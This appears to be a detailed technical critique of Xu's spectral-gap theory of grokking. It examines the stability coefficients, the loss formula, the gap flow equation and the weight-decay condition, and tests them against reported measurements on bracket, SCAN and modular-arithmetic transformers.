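The coefficient depends on differences between eigenvalues, but the gap position depends on ratios between strengths, and the largest difference and largest ratio can fall at different positions. With strengths 12, 8, 5 and 2, the largest ratio is 2.5, at position 3, but the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues is 80, at position 1. Xu argues that the position of the largest ratio is special because the directions above it are, as a group, the best protected against turning. Xu acknowledges that this holds only if one gap dominates the spectrum, and says that one did in every experiment. But in GPT-2 the most common gap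 position accounted for only about half the windows, which suggests that no single gap dominated there for long.

A more serious problem is that ΔG does not show whether a direction in parameter space has turned, because the Gram matrix depends only on the lengths of the updates and the angles between them. For example, a network could move in a circle, with each update of length 1 and turned 30 degrees from the one before. If the window holds two updates, every window has the same Gram matrix, so ΔG is zero and both directions have a coefficient of 1. But the leading direction lies midway between the two updates, so it turns by 30 degrees each time the window moves.

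The opposite error is also possible, where directions that never turn get a coefficient of 0. If the four-parameter network repeats its four updates in the same order forever, each update that enters the window is identical to the one that leaves, so the directions stay fixed. But the entries of the Gram matrix change position, so ‖ΔG‖ is about 136 and every coefficient is 0.

Xu points out elsewhere in the paper that the motion of these directions depends on a different matrix, XᵀX, which has one row and one column for each parameter. If the coefficient used the change in that matrix, it would correctly drop below 1 for the circling network and rise to 1 for the repeating one.

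### The formula that links stability to learning

Xu then uses α to weight each direction's contribution to learning. The expected change in validation loss at one training step, apart from a small noise term, is

ΔL_val ≈ −η Σ α_j (v_j · ∇L_train)(v_j · ∇L_val)

where the sum runs over all W directions in the window. The first bracket is how strongly the training gradient pushes the network along direction j. The second is how much the validation loss responds to movement in that direction.

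This formula links a direction being unseparated to the model not yet generalising. During the delay, a generalising direction has positive brackets, but its neighbours are so close in strength that α_j is near 0 and its term contributes almost nothing to the sum. When a gap opens, α_j rises towards 1 and the validation loss starts to fall, even if the gradient along the direction has not changed.

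The weight enters the derivation when Xu compares the direction computed from the window with an underlying true direction. An angle between the two shrinks the computed direction's inner product with a gradient. Xu takes the shrinkage factor to be √α_j, so a product of two such inner products carries a factor of α_j.

### The network learns the same amount in any set of directions

The main objection to the formula is that the optimiser never uses the singular vectors of past updates. They exist only in the calculation of someone studying the run. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by −η∇L_train, and to first order this changes the validation loss by

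ΔL_val ≈ −η ∇L_val · ∇L_train

The inner product of two vectors is the same in every orthonormal basis (a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the space), so it does not depend on how well separated the basis directions are.

A model with two parameters might have a training gradient of (1, 1) and a validation gradient of (1, −0.2). Along the horizontal axis, the product of the two gradients' components is 1 × 1 = 1, so this direction generalises. Along the vertical axis, the product is 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2, so movement that lowers the training loss raises the validation loss slightly. The two products sum to 0.8.

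Turning both directions by 45 degrees lines one up with the training gradient, giving a product of 0.8, and makes the other perpendicular to it, giving a product of 0. The total is still 0.8, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the validation loss falls by 0.008 both before and after the turn. If the two directions had equal strength and both coefficients were 0, Xu's formula would predict no fall.

The error is in the step that introduces √α. When a computed direction turns away from the true one, its inner product with the gradient shrinks, but the lost part moves to the neighbouring direction it has mixed with. If α equalled the squared cosine of the turn, it would be 0.5 for both directions in the 45-degree example, and the formula would keep only 0.4 of the 0.8, even though the network still gains the full amount.

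In an argument about which gap matters most, Xu gives a version of the loss formula without α and says that it holds for any optimiser. Xu also notes that when two leading directions mix, the projection of the gradient onto the whole leading group stays the same. The same is true of two directions below the gap, or of a generalising direction that has mixed with its neighbours. Xu treats the directions below the gap differently, arguing that their inner products with the gradient change sign from step to step and average out. But reversing a direction reverses the sign of both brackets in its term, so their product stays the same.

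The objection also applies to AdamW and momentum. AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the update no longer points along −∇L_train. But the first-order change in validation loss is still the inner product of ∇L_val with that update, which is the same in every basis. Momentum uses past gradients, but the weights it gives them do not depend on any gap between singular values.

Without a gap, a researcher may therefore fail to find a generalising direction in the spectrum, even though the missing gap does not slow the network's movement along that direction. The gap could explain the delay only if it affected learning in some way that is not in this formula.

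### Coherence over many steps

The best reply is that we should look at many steps rather than one, because grokking takes thousands of steps and small movements add up only if they keep pointing the same way. A hundred steps of length 1 in one direction move the network a distance of 100, while a hundred steps in unrelated directions typically move it only about 10. If an unseparated direction turns from step to step, movement along it might largely cancel.

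Such cancellation is possible, but a missing gap does not imply it. In the earlier example with updates (2, 2) and (2, −2), no gap separates "right" from "up". Yet if the network keeps alternating between these updates, it moves steadily to the right, covering 200 units in 100 steps, with no net movement upwards.

The gap could also result from the gradient becoming steadier. When the gradient for some skill keeps changing direction, it spreads movement over several directions in the window, and none of them is strong. If the gradient settles on one direction, the same amount of movement is concentrated there, and that direction becomes stronger than the others. The steadier gradient would then speed up learning and open a gap at about the same time.

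Supporting the reply would require tracking movement along a fixed generalising direction, chosen without using the singular vectors. One candidate is the line from the network's memorising state to its later generalising state. If the reply is right, steps along this line should mostly cancel during the delay and stop cancelling when the gap opens. The experiment would also have to show that closing the gap brings the cancellation back, since otherwise the steadier movement might be what opens the gap.

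### Self-reinforcement

Xu also argues that a wide gap keeps itself open. A wide gap makes the leading directions well defined. In Xu's view, these directions then stay consistently aligned with the gradient, which keeps their strengths high and so maintains the gap. Below the gap, this loop cannot start because strengths are close together and alignment with the gradient is erratic.

The weak step in Xu's argument is the one from well-defined directions to a consistent gradient. The gradient depends on the parameters and the training data, and it would be the same if nobody had computed the singular vectors. A consistent gradient can produce well-defined leading directions, but Xu's argument also requires well-defined directions to make the gradient consistent.

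That influence would show up if the gradient became less aligned with a leading direction when a neighbouring direction became equally strong and nothing else changed. One way to test for this would be to add an oscillation along a direction that doesn't affect the network's outputs, strong enough to close the gap. Learning along the generalising direction should then falter if the self-reinforcement argument is right, but continue as before if the basis-independence objection is right.

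Even if the loop exists, it explains little about grokking. Xu says that it explains why an existing gap persists, and leaves the formation of gaps to other mechanisms. The loop is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a generalising direction slowly gains strength during the delay. If directions without a gap receive only erratic driving that averages out, nothing steadily strengthens an unseparated generalising direction. This difficulty would not arise if weight decay weakened the memorising directions, because the generalising direction would not need to gain strength.

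### Stability coefficients in the language models

Xu tested whether stability is higher above the gap than below it. In the 21 GPT-2 windows whose largest ratio was at position 2, the average coefficients were:

| Directions in GPT-2 | Average α |
|---|---|
| 1 (above the gap) | 0.82 |
| 2 and 3 (either side of the gap) | 0.23 |
| 4 to 10 (further below) | about 0 |

TinyStories, where the gap was usually at position 1, had no directions in the top category. Its averages were 0.57 beside the gap and 0.01 further below.

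Xu calls the GPT-2 ordering "a direct, model-free observation" of how stable the eigenvectors are. If the coefficients were calculated from the definition of α, as the paper indicates, the test did not measure whether the eigenvectors turned. Within any one window, ‖ΔG‖ is the same for all ten directions, so the direction with the widest gap around it always gets the highest α. The ordering therefore shows only that eigenvalues are further apart at the top of the spectrum than at the bottom. The size of the coefficients gives some information about how fast the Gram matrix changes, but it also depends on C. With C = 4, a direction at 0.23 would drop to 0.

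Measuring stability itself would be simple. One could estimate direction j in two successive windows, measure the angle between the two estimates in parameter space, and compare it with the angle predicted from the gap.

### The decomposition test

Xu's most direct test of the loss formula used a small transformer with about 315,000 parameters, trained with weight decay on three modular arithmetic tasks at once. The test covers one training run, at nine points between steps 8,000 and 24,000, while the network was grokking. At each point, Xu computed the main directions of a window of updates centred on that step. Xu predicted each direction's importance as α_j times the two gradient products in the loss formula, then compared these predictions with an estimate of how much movement along each direction changed the loss.

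For this test, Xu computed α differently, by splitting each window in half and checking how well each direction in one half matched its counterpart in the other. This comes closer to measuring stability than the formula with ΔG does.

The scores below are rank correlations, which equal 1 when the prediction puts the directions in the right order and are near 0 when it does no better than chance.

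| Updates in the window | Training steps covered | Score with α | Score without α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Including α made the predictions much worse for windows of 10 and 20 but better for windows of 30 and 40. Xu's explanation is that half of a short window contains too few updates to estimate the stability of the weaker directions. That is plausible, but most of Xu's other measurements use windows of 10 or fewer, so the evidence for α comes from longer windows than most of the evidence about gaps.

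The highest score in the table, 0.76, comes from the shortest window without α. Part of α's advantage at longer windows arises because the score without α halves between windows of 20 and 40 updates. A window of 40 updates covers half of the period under study and includes updates from up to 4,000 steps after the moment it describes, so its directions may fit that moment less well.

The test also changed nothing in training, although Xu describes it as a causal intervention. The "actual" importance of a direction is a first-order Taylor estimate, equal to the validation gradient along the direction multiplied by the network's movement along it. The predicted importance contains the same validation gradient, so the two would be correlated to some extent whatever the value of α. Whether α helps to predict how far the network moves along each direction remains to be tested. It might do so even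 if the gap plays no role, because a direction that appears in both halves of a long window is one along which the network has kept moving.

The central claim is that when directions are unseparated, the validation loss should fall by less than the gradients alone imply. Rank correlation cannot test this, because it compares only the order of the directions. A test would need to compare the summed prediction, with and without α, against the real change in loss. Xu reports one such comparison for the total. The first-order estimate, which does not include α, had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual change in test loss across the nine points.

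Xu also checked whether a direction's strength alone predicted its importance during the transition, and found a rank correlation of about 0. While the network was learning to generalise, the strongest directions were no more likely than the others to be lowering the loss.

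## What would open the gap, and the delay and abruptness this predicts

To explain grokking, a theory based on gaps must show that a gap helps a network learn, and also explain why the gap opens thousands of steps after memorisation and why test accuracy then rises so fast. Xu derives an equation for how the gap changes at each training step and bases both explanations on it.

### The gap flow equation

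For a gap at position 1, between the two strongest directions, the equation is

dg/dt ≈ −η(h₁ − h₂)σ̄ − η(h̄ + ω)g + ηW(G₁²/σ₁ − G₂²/σ₂)

Here g = σ₁ − σ₂, and dg/dt is its change per training step. h is the curvature of the loss along a direction, and a bar marks an average over the two directions. The learning rate η, weight decay ω and window length W are as before. G is the effective gradient, the combined effect of the loss gradient and weight decay along a direction. Gaps at other positions follow the same equation.

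The curvature term, −η(h₁ − h₂)σ̄, arises because the gradient fades fastest along sharply curved directions, where the network soon reaches the minimum. If the stronger direction is also more sharply curved, it weakens faster than its neighbour and the gap narrows. The damping term, −η(h̄ + ω)g, shrinks any gap in proportion to its size. The driving term, which contains the two values of G, widens the gap if the push is sufficiently greater along the stronger direction.

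If the strengths are 12 and 10, the curvatures are 0.5 and 0.1, η = 0.001 and ω = 1, then curvature reduces the gap of 2 by 0.0044 per step and damping reduces it by 0.0026. The driving term must therefore add at least 0.007 per step to keep the gap from shrinking.

All three terms can open a gap, although Xu concludes that only the driving term can. The curvature term is positive when the stronger direction is the flatter one, so swapping the two curvatures in the example would add 0.0044 per step. The stronger direction should normally be the flatter one, because by Xu's argument about the Hessian, the flattest directions accumulate the most movement. The damping term makes the gap grow if h̄ is negative enough to outweigh weight decay. Xu found directions with a curvature of about −63 in networks learning addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, and a weight decay of 1 could not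 offset an h̄ that low.

A more basic problem is that the driving term is far too large. Suppose the push along a direction is constant at G = 1, with η = 0.001 and W = 10. Each update moves the network 0.001 along that direction, so the direction's strength stays at 0.001 × √10, or about 0.003. Yet the driving term would raise the strength by ηWG²/σ, or about 3, at every step, which is a thousand times the strength itself. Xu calls this part of the equation a "crude closure", a simple stand-in for a quantity that the theory does not supply. At most, its sign is informative.

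### What the derivation assumes

Xu assumes that AdamW's preconditioner, the matrix that rescales the gradient, commutes with the Hessian, so applying the two in either order gives the same result. This assumption gives each direction its own curvature, so the gradient along it shrinks without affecting the gradient in other directions.

For plain gradient descent, the preconditioner leaves the gradient unchanged, so it commutes exactly with the Hessian. For AdamW, the two nearly commute if the Hessian is nearly diagonal, meaning that changing one parameter hardly affects the gradient of another. For Muon, they generally do not commute.

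Xu lists the instability of close directions, the repulsion between eigenvalues and the definitions of the gap as independent of this assumption. The gap flow equation depends on it weakly. If the assumption fails, the gap still changes for the same kinds of reason, but the exact coefficients are no longer reliable. The formulas for how long a gap takes to open or close, which matter most for the delay, depend on it strongly. Every grokking run discussed in this section used AdamW.

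Besides commuting, the equation requires the main directions of the updates to be eigenvectors of the Hessian, which they usually are not, even for plain gradient descent. Updates from a few short steps of gradient descent are almost parallel, so their leading direction is essentially the gradient, which normally mixes many Hessian eigenvectors.

For example, suppose the Hessian has 2s on its diagonal and 1s off it, the main directions of the updates are horizontal and vertical, and the gradient is (0, 1). According to Xu's derivation, the horizontal part of the gradient should stay at zero, but one step with η = 0.01 changes the gradient to (−0.01, 0.98). The vertical part of the gradient has changed the horizontal part, even though the preconditioner commutes with the Hessian.

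### Two routes to an opening

The generalising direction could move above its neighbours by growing, or the memorising direction could shrink until it no longer competes.

Xu shows that if the gradient changes in proportion to the network's movement, as it would in a valley of fixed shape, the sum of the squared strengths can only fall. One direction's squared strength can then grow only if those of others fall by at least as much, and even this happens only because the measured directions turn.

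Real growth must therefore come from changes in the shape of the loss. Suppose a network's output depends on the product of two parameters, a and b. While b is close to zero, changing a has little effect on the output, so the gradient on a is small. As b grows, so does the gradient on a. A generalising direction could gain strength in this way, as growth in one part of the network increases the gradient on another.

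Xu has no formula that predicts how fast this happens in a given network, but proposes measuring it as the part of the gradient's change that the other terms don't explain. This is a reasonable way to describe a finished run, but it can't predict when a gap will open, because a term defined as the remainder makes the equation balance whatever the network does.

Weight decay alone does not open the gap, because its damping term shrinks the strengths of the memorising and generalising directions by the same factor. This narrows their difference and leaves their ratio unchanged. Weight decay can remove the memorising direction and spare the generalising one only if something else distinguishes them.

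### The condition on weight decay

For Xu, curvature makes the distinction. Grokking requires

λ_gen/N > ω > λ_mem/N

where λ_gen and λ_mem are the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel for the generalising and memorising patterns, and N is the number of training examples. Each fraction approximates the curvature along the matching direction. Weight decay must therefore be smaller than the curvature of the generalising direction and larger than that of the memorising one.

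Xu expects memorisation to persist and no gap to open if weight decay is too weak. If it is too strong, it suppresses the generalising direction as well. Without any weight decay, the generalising direction is not separated from the others and the network never groks.

The condition can be read as a rule about where parameters end up. Suppose gradient descent on the training loss alone would bring a parameter to the value x. Weight decay pulls it towards zero, so it settles at xh/(h + ω) instead. This is more than half of x if h is larger than ω, and less than half if h is smaller. The table applies this to a generalising direction with curvature 2 and a memorising direction with curvature 0.1.

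| ω | Generalising part kept | Memorising part kept | Memorising strength ÷ generalising strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 67% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 67% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | 1.05 |

At ω = 1, the network keeps most of what generalises and loses most of what it memorised, as the condition predicts. The last column gives the strengths of the two directions in the updates, using Xu's formula for very long windows and assuming equal gradients. The memorising direction is stronger at every setting, and more weight decay only brings the two strengths closer together. So the condition can hold without weight decay lifting the generalising direction above a gap.

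Xu's claim that networks never grok at ω = 0 does not follow either. Xu argues that a direction's strength grows without limit as its curvature approaches zero. In Xu's full formula, the strength approaches η√W × G, which is finite because ten updates can add up to only a finite amount of movement. This is consistent with the networks mentioned earlier that generalised without weight decay.

A sweep of weight decay gives a rough test of the condition. Xu trained networks on addition and multiplication together, and all those with weight decay ω = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 1 grokked, while those with ω = 0 did not within the steps allowed. If one pair of curvatures applies to the whole sweep, the condition requires the memorising curvature to be below 0.1 and the generalising curvature to be above 1. On the bracket task, Xu found nearly the opposite, with a curvature of 0.08 along the leading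 direction of a network that had grokked and up to 1.84 along weaker directions of one that had only memorised. The comparison is loose, because the leading direction may not be the generalising one and AdamW's rescaling changes the curvature that matters, but it does not support the condition.

### Weight decay as damping and as a push

Weight decay appears explicitly only in the damping term, where increasing it can only help to close a gap. Yet Xu credits weight decay with opening the gap that ends the delay.

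The way out that Xu suggests is through the effective gradient, which for each direction v is

G = (rescaled loss gradient along v) + ω × (position of the parameters along v)

The second part affects some directions more than others, because weight decay pulls hardest along directions in which the parameters are large. Weight decay can therefore make one direction stronger than another. In principle, this removes the contradiction, because weight decay can widen a gap through the driving term while narrowing it through damping.

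But weight decay may open the wrong gap. Suppose the parameters extend 50 units along a memorising direction, with ω = 1, and the loss gradient exactly balances the pull of weight decay. The net gradient G is then zero, so the parameters don't move along that direction and it has no strength. If the opposing loss gradient falls from 50 to 40, G becomes 10. With η = 0.001, the parameters move back towards zero by 0.01 per step.

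The memorising direction has thus gained strength in the updates just as the network began to lose what it had memorised. Shrinking the parameters along a direction is a movement along it, and strength measures movement whether the parameters grow or shrink. When Xu describes weight decay as weakening the memorising direction, this could mean that the parameters along it get smaller or that recent movement along it decreases. Only the movement affects the gap, and at first it can increase while the parameters shrink.

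The same difficulty affects a later explanation of what happens at grokking. Xu studied the bracket task and SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. On both, weight decay supplied at least 95 per cent of the movement along the leading direction at the time of grokking. Xu says that weight decay then maintains the gap through the damping term. Damping cannot maintain a gap, so any such effect of weight decay must come through G.

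Measured gaps fit the damping role better. On modular arithmetic, Xu found that the gap between the second and third eigenvalues shrank in all 12 grokking runs, 40-fold on average, and in none of the 12 matching runs without weight decay. With η = 0.001 and ω = 1, damping alone would shrink an eigenvalue gap about 55-fold in 2,000 steps.

### How long a gap takes to open

Near the moment of opening, the curvature and driving terms can be treated as a constant, c. The equation becomes

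dg/dt = c − g/τ, with τ = 1/(η(h̄ + ω))

If c is positive, the gap grows until damping balances it, at a final size g* = cτ. Starting from zero, it follows

g(t) = g*(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The gap reaches half its final size after 0.69τ, 90 per cent after 2.3τ and 99 per cent after 4.6τ. Xu omits ω from τ in the printed formula for the opening time, but includes it in a relaxation time elsewhere in the paper. With η = 0.001, ω = 1 and h̄ = 0.1, τ is about 900 steps if ω is included and 10,000 if it is not.

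At the usual settings for modular arithmetic (η = 0.001 and ω = 1), τ is about 1,000 steps if curvature is small. The addition network grokked at about step 2,900, so the order of magnitude is right.

The formula also predicts that τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate and, if curvature is small, to weight decay. Two sets of runs can test this. The first is the weight-decay sweep on addition and multiplication together. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports the second, a learning-rate sweep on the bracket task and SCAN with ω = 1 throughout. The values of τ below assume negligible curvature.

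| Task | η | ω | τ (steps) | Steps to grok | Steps to grok ÷ τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 13,300 | 13 |
| Addition and multiplication | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 16,300 | 8 |
| Addition and multiplication | 0.001 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 45,200 | 9 |
| Addition and multiplication | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 98,000 | 10 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 4,900 | 4.9 |
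| Brackets | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 |
| Brackets | 0.00003 | 1 | 33,000 | 68,000 | 2.0 |
| SCAN | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.7 |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 6,900 | 0.7 |
| SCAN | 0.00001 | 1 | 100,000 | 115,000 | 1.2 |

Within each task, the time to grok roughly follows τ, even where τ changes a hundredfold. Some rows come from a single run, but the agreement is good enough to suggest that ηω determines how quickly grokking happens when weight decay is on.

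Any process that depends on weight decay shrinking something takes a time proportional to 1/(ηω), so this scaling is not evidence for a gap. An explanation based on the overall size of the parameters leads to the same scaling.

The last column is harder for a gap theory to explain. The networks learning addition and multiplication took 8 to 13 times τ to grok, but a gap reaches 99 per cent of its final size within 4.6τ of starting to open. Most of their delay must therefore come before the gap starts to grow, while c is still zero or negative.

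### The wait before the gap starts to grow

The gap flow equation takes the gradients and curvatures as given, so it does not predict when c becomes positive. Xu defines the turning point as the moment when the difference in curvature exactly offsets the difference in driving, but this condition does not determine how long the network takes to reach it.

For a rough estimate of the shrinking route, suppose the memorising direction's strength decays exponentially at a rate of 1/τ per step while the generalising direction's strength stays constant. If the memorising direction starts r times as strong, the two are equally strong after τ × ln r steps. With r = 1.2 and τ = 1,000, that takes only about 180 steps.

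The memorising direction would have to start about 11 times as strong as the generalising direction to explain the 2,400 steps between memorising and generalising in the addition network, and several hundred thousand times as strong to explain the 13,300 steps in the first row of the table. Both figures conflict with the account's central claim that the generalising direction has nearly the same strength as its neighbours during the delay.

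Directions of similar strength could stay that way for thousands of steps if growth and shrinkage almost balanced throughout. The generalising direction could also take that long to grow if its growth rate were far below 1/τ. In either case, the length of the delay would depend on what sets the balance or the growth rate, and the theory does not yet predict either.

### Whether the opening is abrupt

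Xu attributes the abruptness of grokking to the Davis–Kahan theorem, arguing that even a small gap is enough to make a direction stable. The stability coefficient α makes this testable. If the average strength and the size of the change in the Gram matrix stay constant, then

α = 1 − (g₀/g)²

where g₀ is the gap at which α first rises above zero. It reaches 0.75 when the gap is twice g₀, and 0.96 when the gap is five times g₀. Combining this with the growth formula gives the times below, in steps after the gap starts to grow, for τ = 1,000.

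| g₀ as a share of the final gap | α leaves 0 | α reaches 0.75 | α reaches 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 51 |
| 10% | 105 | 223 | 693 |
| 40% | 511 | 1,609 | never |

With g₀ at a tenth of the final gap, α stays at zero for 105 steps and then takes another 118 to reach 0.75, which is too gradual to be a sudden switch after a long wait. Changing g₀ doesn't make the rise abrupt. α reaches 0.75 only when the gap has doubled from g₀ to 2g₀, and the gap grows more slowly as it widens, so the rise to 0.75 always takes at least as long as the wait.

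Repulsion between eigenvalues makes the opening even smoother. Near a crossing, Xu adds a term to the equation that pushes the two strengths apart and grows as 1/g. If this term alone would hold the gap at 0.1 when c is zero, the gap settles at about 0.01 when cτ is −1 and at about 1.01 when cτ is +1. The gap doesn't jump as c passes through zero, so it widens slowly if c changes slowly.

A rise over a few hundred steps can still look abrupt on a graph that covers 10,000 or more, so the theory is compatible with a fast rise in test accuracy. But the striking contrast in grokking between a long plateau and a short rise has to come from the long period before c turns positive.

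### The direct check of the equation

Xu reports one direct check of the gap flow equation, in GPT-2 124M. If damping dominates, wide gaps should tend to shrink, so a gap's size should correlate negatively with its rate of change. The correlation was +0.08, and the gap's size explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in its rate of change. Xu calls the result inconclusive, because the curvature and driving terms could outweigh damping and the curvatures can't be determined from the spectrum alone.

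That explanation is fair, and the check was weak anyway. With the fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00003 and weight decay of 0.1, τ would be about 333,000 steps if curvature were negligible, but the measurements covered only about 8,000. Xu estimates elsewhere that a few Hessian eigenvalues in this model exceed 3,333, and in directions that steep, τ would be less than 10 steps. Without knowing the curvature, we can't tell whether damping should have been too slow to detect or almost immediate. A negative correlation would not have proved much either, since anything that fluctuates around a steady level tends to fall after it has been high.

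Xu lists predicting when grokking happens as an open problem, and asks whether solving the gap flow equation for the time the gap opens could give that prediction. That solution would cover only the period after the gap starts to grow. Predicting the rest of the delay would require a theory of how the gradients and curvatures change while test accuracy is still flat.

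## Gap measurements in networks that grok

If Xu's account is right, a gap should open in a network's updates at about the time test accuracy starts to rise. Xu measured gaps in small transformers that grok on brackets, SCAN commands and modular arithmetic. The gap Xu tracks in the updates, however, closes by the time the network generalises. Gaps do open in the weight matrices, but before generalisation on some tasks and after it on others.

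| Task | Matrix | Gap | What the gap does | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, SCAN | query weights | first ÷ second singular value | opens | after generalisation |
| Brackets, SCAN | query weights | second − third singular value | closes | after generalisation |
| Brackets, SCAN | update Gram matrix | second − third eigenvalue | closes | by the grokking step |
| Modular arithmetic | query weights | first − second singular value | nearly closes, then opens | before generalisation |
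| Modular arithmetic | attention weights | second − third eigenvalue | closes | before generalisation |
| Modular arithmetic | update Gram matrix | second − third eigenvalue | closes | by the grokking step |

### Brackets and SCAN

The bracket task, known as Dyck-1, uses strings of 24 brackets. Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 150,000 parameters on 50 strings and tested it on 5,000. For SCAN, Xu trained a six-layer network with about 1.5 million parameters on 2,048 commands. Xu trained each network from three random seeds with a weight decay of 1, and again with none. All six runs with weight decay grokked, and none of the others did.

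On brackets, the first singular value of the query matrix was at most 1.19 times the second at the grokking step and thousands of times larger by the end of training. On SCAN, Xu found that this ratio was 1.02 to 1.11 at the grokking step and 6.3 to 12.4 at the end. Without weight decay, the ratio stayed below 1.2. The top two singular values are therefore no more separated in a network at its grokking step than in a network that never groks.

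The gap opened because the second singular value fell almost to zero, without any growth in the first. In one bracket run, the largest value fell from about 1.39 to about 1.24 by step 20,000, while the second fell from about 1.36 to less than 0.001. Xu concludes that this separation is a consequence of grokking and that weight decay produces it after the network has generalised.

The measured date of grokking depends on the test accuracy threshold used to define it. For the spectral measurements, Xu dated grokking to the first step with 95 per cent test accuracy. For a learning-rate sweep in the same paper, Xu required 98 per cent at three evaluations in a row, which gave much later dates for runs with the same seeds and learning rates.

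| Task | Steps to 95 per cent | Steps to a sustained 98 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets (three seeds) | 600; 1,400; 1,000 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| SCAN (three seeds) | 3,000; 4,000; 2,500 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |

Dating generalisation by a stricter accuracy threshold doesn't show that the query-matrix gap causes it, because a network at 95 per cent already gets most unseen cases right. But a lead or lag of a few hundred steps means little when changing the threshold can move the date by thousands of steps.

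Xu's account is about updates, so the update Gram matrix matters more. Xu computed it from the attention weights alone. The windows were three updates long for brackets and five for SCAN, because the networks grokked too soon for longer ones.

| Run | Largest second − third gap before grokking | Gap at the grokking step | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, seed 42 | 3.88 | 0.081 | 48-fold |
| Brackets, seed 137 | 11.34 | 0.240 | 47-fold |
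| Brackets, seed 2024 | 10.11 | 2.230 | 4.5-fold |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 27.73 | 0.555 | 50-fold |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 26.59 | 0.858 | 31-fold |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 8.21 | 0.166 | 50-fold |

The gap fell by an average of 33-fold on brackets and 43-fold on SCAN, although it fell only 4.5-fold in one bracket run. These falls are measured from the highest value before grokking, and a fluctuating quantity will usually be lower later than at its peak. The bracket runs also have very few data points. The third grokked at step 1,000 with a checkpoint every 200 steps, which gives five updates and only three windows. Xu retrained two of the six networks with more frequent checkpoints, and in both the gap fluctuated as it fell.

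Xu reports that the main gap in these updates was between the first and second directions (a gap position of 1) in every run, and that the leading direction dominated throughout training, with ratios of about 2 to 6 at the gap. That doesn't fit well with the idea that no direction stands out during the delay before generalisation. The spectral-gap account could still hold if the generalising direction was one of the weaker ones, but then the relevant gap would be further down the spectrum, where these measurements show closing rather than opening.

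### Modular arithmetic

Xu trained the 290,000-parameter transformer described earlier on four modular operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². Each operation had three seeds with a weight decay of 1 and three matching runs without weight decay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* adds networks of slightly over 300,000 parameters that learn two or three operations at once, again with three seeds per setting. Xu used windows of ten updates throughout.

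| Task | Grokking steps | Largest earlier gap | Gap at the grokking step | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2,500–3,100 | 14.6 | 0.56 | 50-fold |
| Multiplication | 2,600–3,000 | 14.7 | 0.39 | 49-fold |
| Subtraction | 3,300–3,700 | 14.4 | 0.48 | 35-fold |
| a² + b² | 2,000–2,500 | 18.9 | 0.94 | 28-fold |
| Two operations at once | 9,700–16,100 | 30.8 | 2.94 | 11-fold |
| Three operations at once | 13,100–26,400 | 31.3 | 0.53 | 63-fold |

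The 40-fold average fall mentioned earlier covers the 12 single-task runs, where the falls ranged from 15- to 110-fold. The gap also shrank in all six multi-task runs. Xu says the fall grows with the complexity of the task, but the networks with two operations had the smallest fall.

Snapshots of the single-task networks are 100 steps apart, so a window of ten updates covers 1,000 steps, a third or more of the training before most of these networks grok. The value "at the grokking step" therefore describes the last part of the delay as much as the moment of generalisation.

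The networks with three operations are a harder test. One reached 90 per cent on multiplication at step 17,900, on a² + b² at step 24,800 and on addition at step 30,500. If separation brings generalisation, we would expect three openings, one for each operation. The Gram analysis assigns each run a single grokking step, so one closing gap has to account for three gains spread over 12,600 steps. Xu suggests that the shared part of the network follows one path and that each operation becomes solvable at its own point along it. If so, something other than the gap determines when each operation generalises.

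The ratio at the gap position gives Xu's account better support. Early in the single-task runs with weight decay, this ratio averaged 1.40, so no direction was much stronger than the next. In the matching runs without weight decay, it was 2.83. Xu explains that memorisation on its own produces updates that all point in much the same direction. A wide gap can therefore exist in a network that fails on unseen data, which is consistent with the account. But Xu tabulates the ratio only for the early phase, so the table can't show whether the ratio rises as the network groks, which is the most important evidence for the account.

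The gap also narrows in the attention weights, but by less. The gap between their second and third eigenvalues fell 6.6-fold on average before grokking, while the ratio of the first to the second rose from about 1.6 to 2.0. Xu presents the Gram measurement as a replication of this result in a different architecture, with two layers instead of one. Yet the three addition runs grokked at steps 3,100, 3,000 and 2,500 in both sets of measurements. Two different architectures are unlikely to match this exactly, so both sets may well come from the same runs.

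### The order of events

Xu also tracks the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Suppose a network has one parameter, batch A moves it halfway towards 0, and batch B moves it halfway towards 10. Starting from 8, A then B takes it to 4 and then 7, while B then A takes it to 9 and then 4.5. The endpoints differ by 2.5. The defect divides that difference by the lengths of the two first steps, 4 and 1:

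D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖) = 2.5 / (4 × 1) = 0.625

where θ_AB is the endpoint when A comes first, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the start. If the gradients didn't change as the parameters moved, the order would make no difference and D would be zero. Xu therefore uses the defect as a cheap measure of curvature.

For one addition run, Xu gives these dates:

1. Around step 1,400, the gap between the second and third singular values of the query matrix shrinks.
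2. Around step 1,700, the first and second singular values nearly coincide.
3. Around step 2,000, the commutator defect rises sharply.
4. Around step 2,700, the query and key matrices reach their greatest disagreement, in the sense that multiplying them in one order or the other gives the most different results.
5. Around step 2,800, the first singular value pulls away from the second.
6. At step 3,100, test accuracy reaches 90 per cent.

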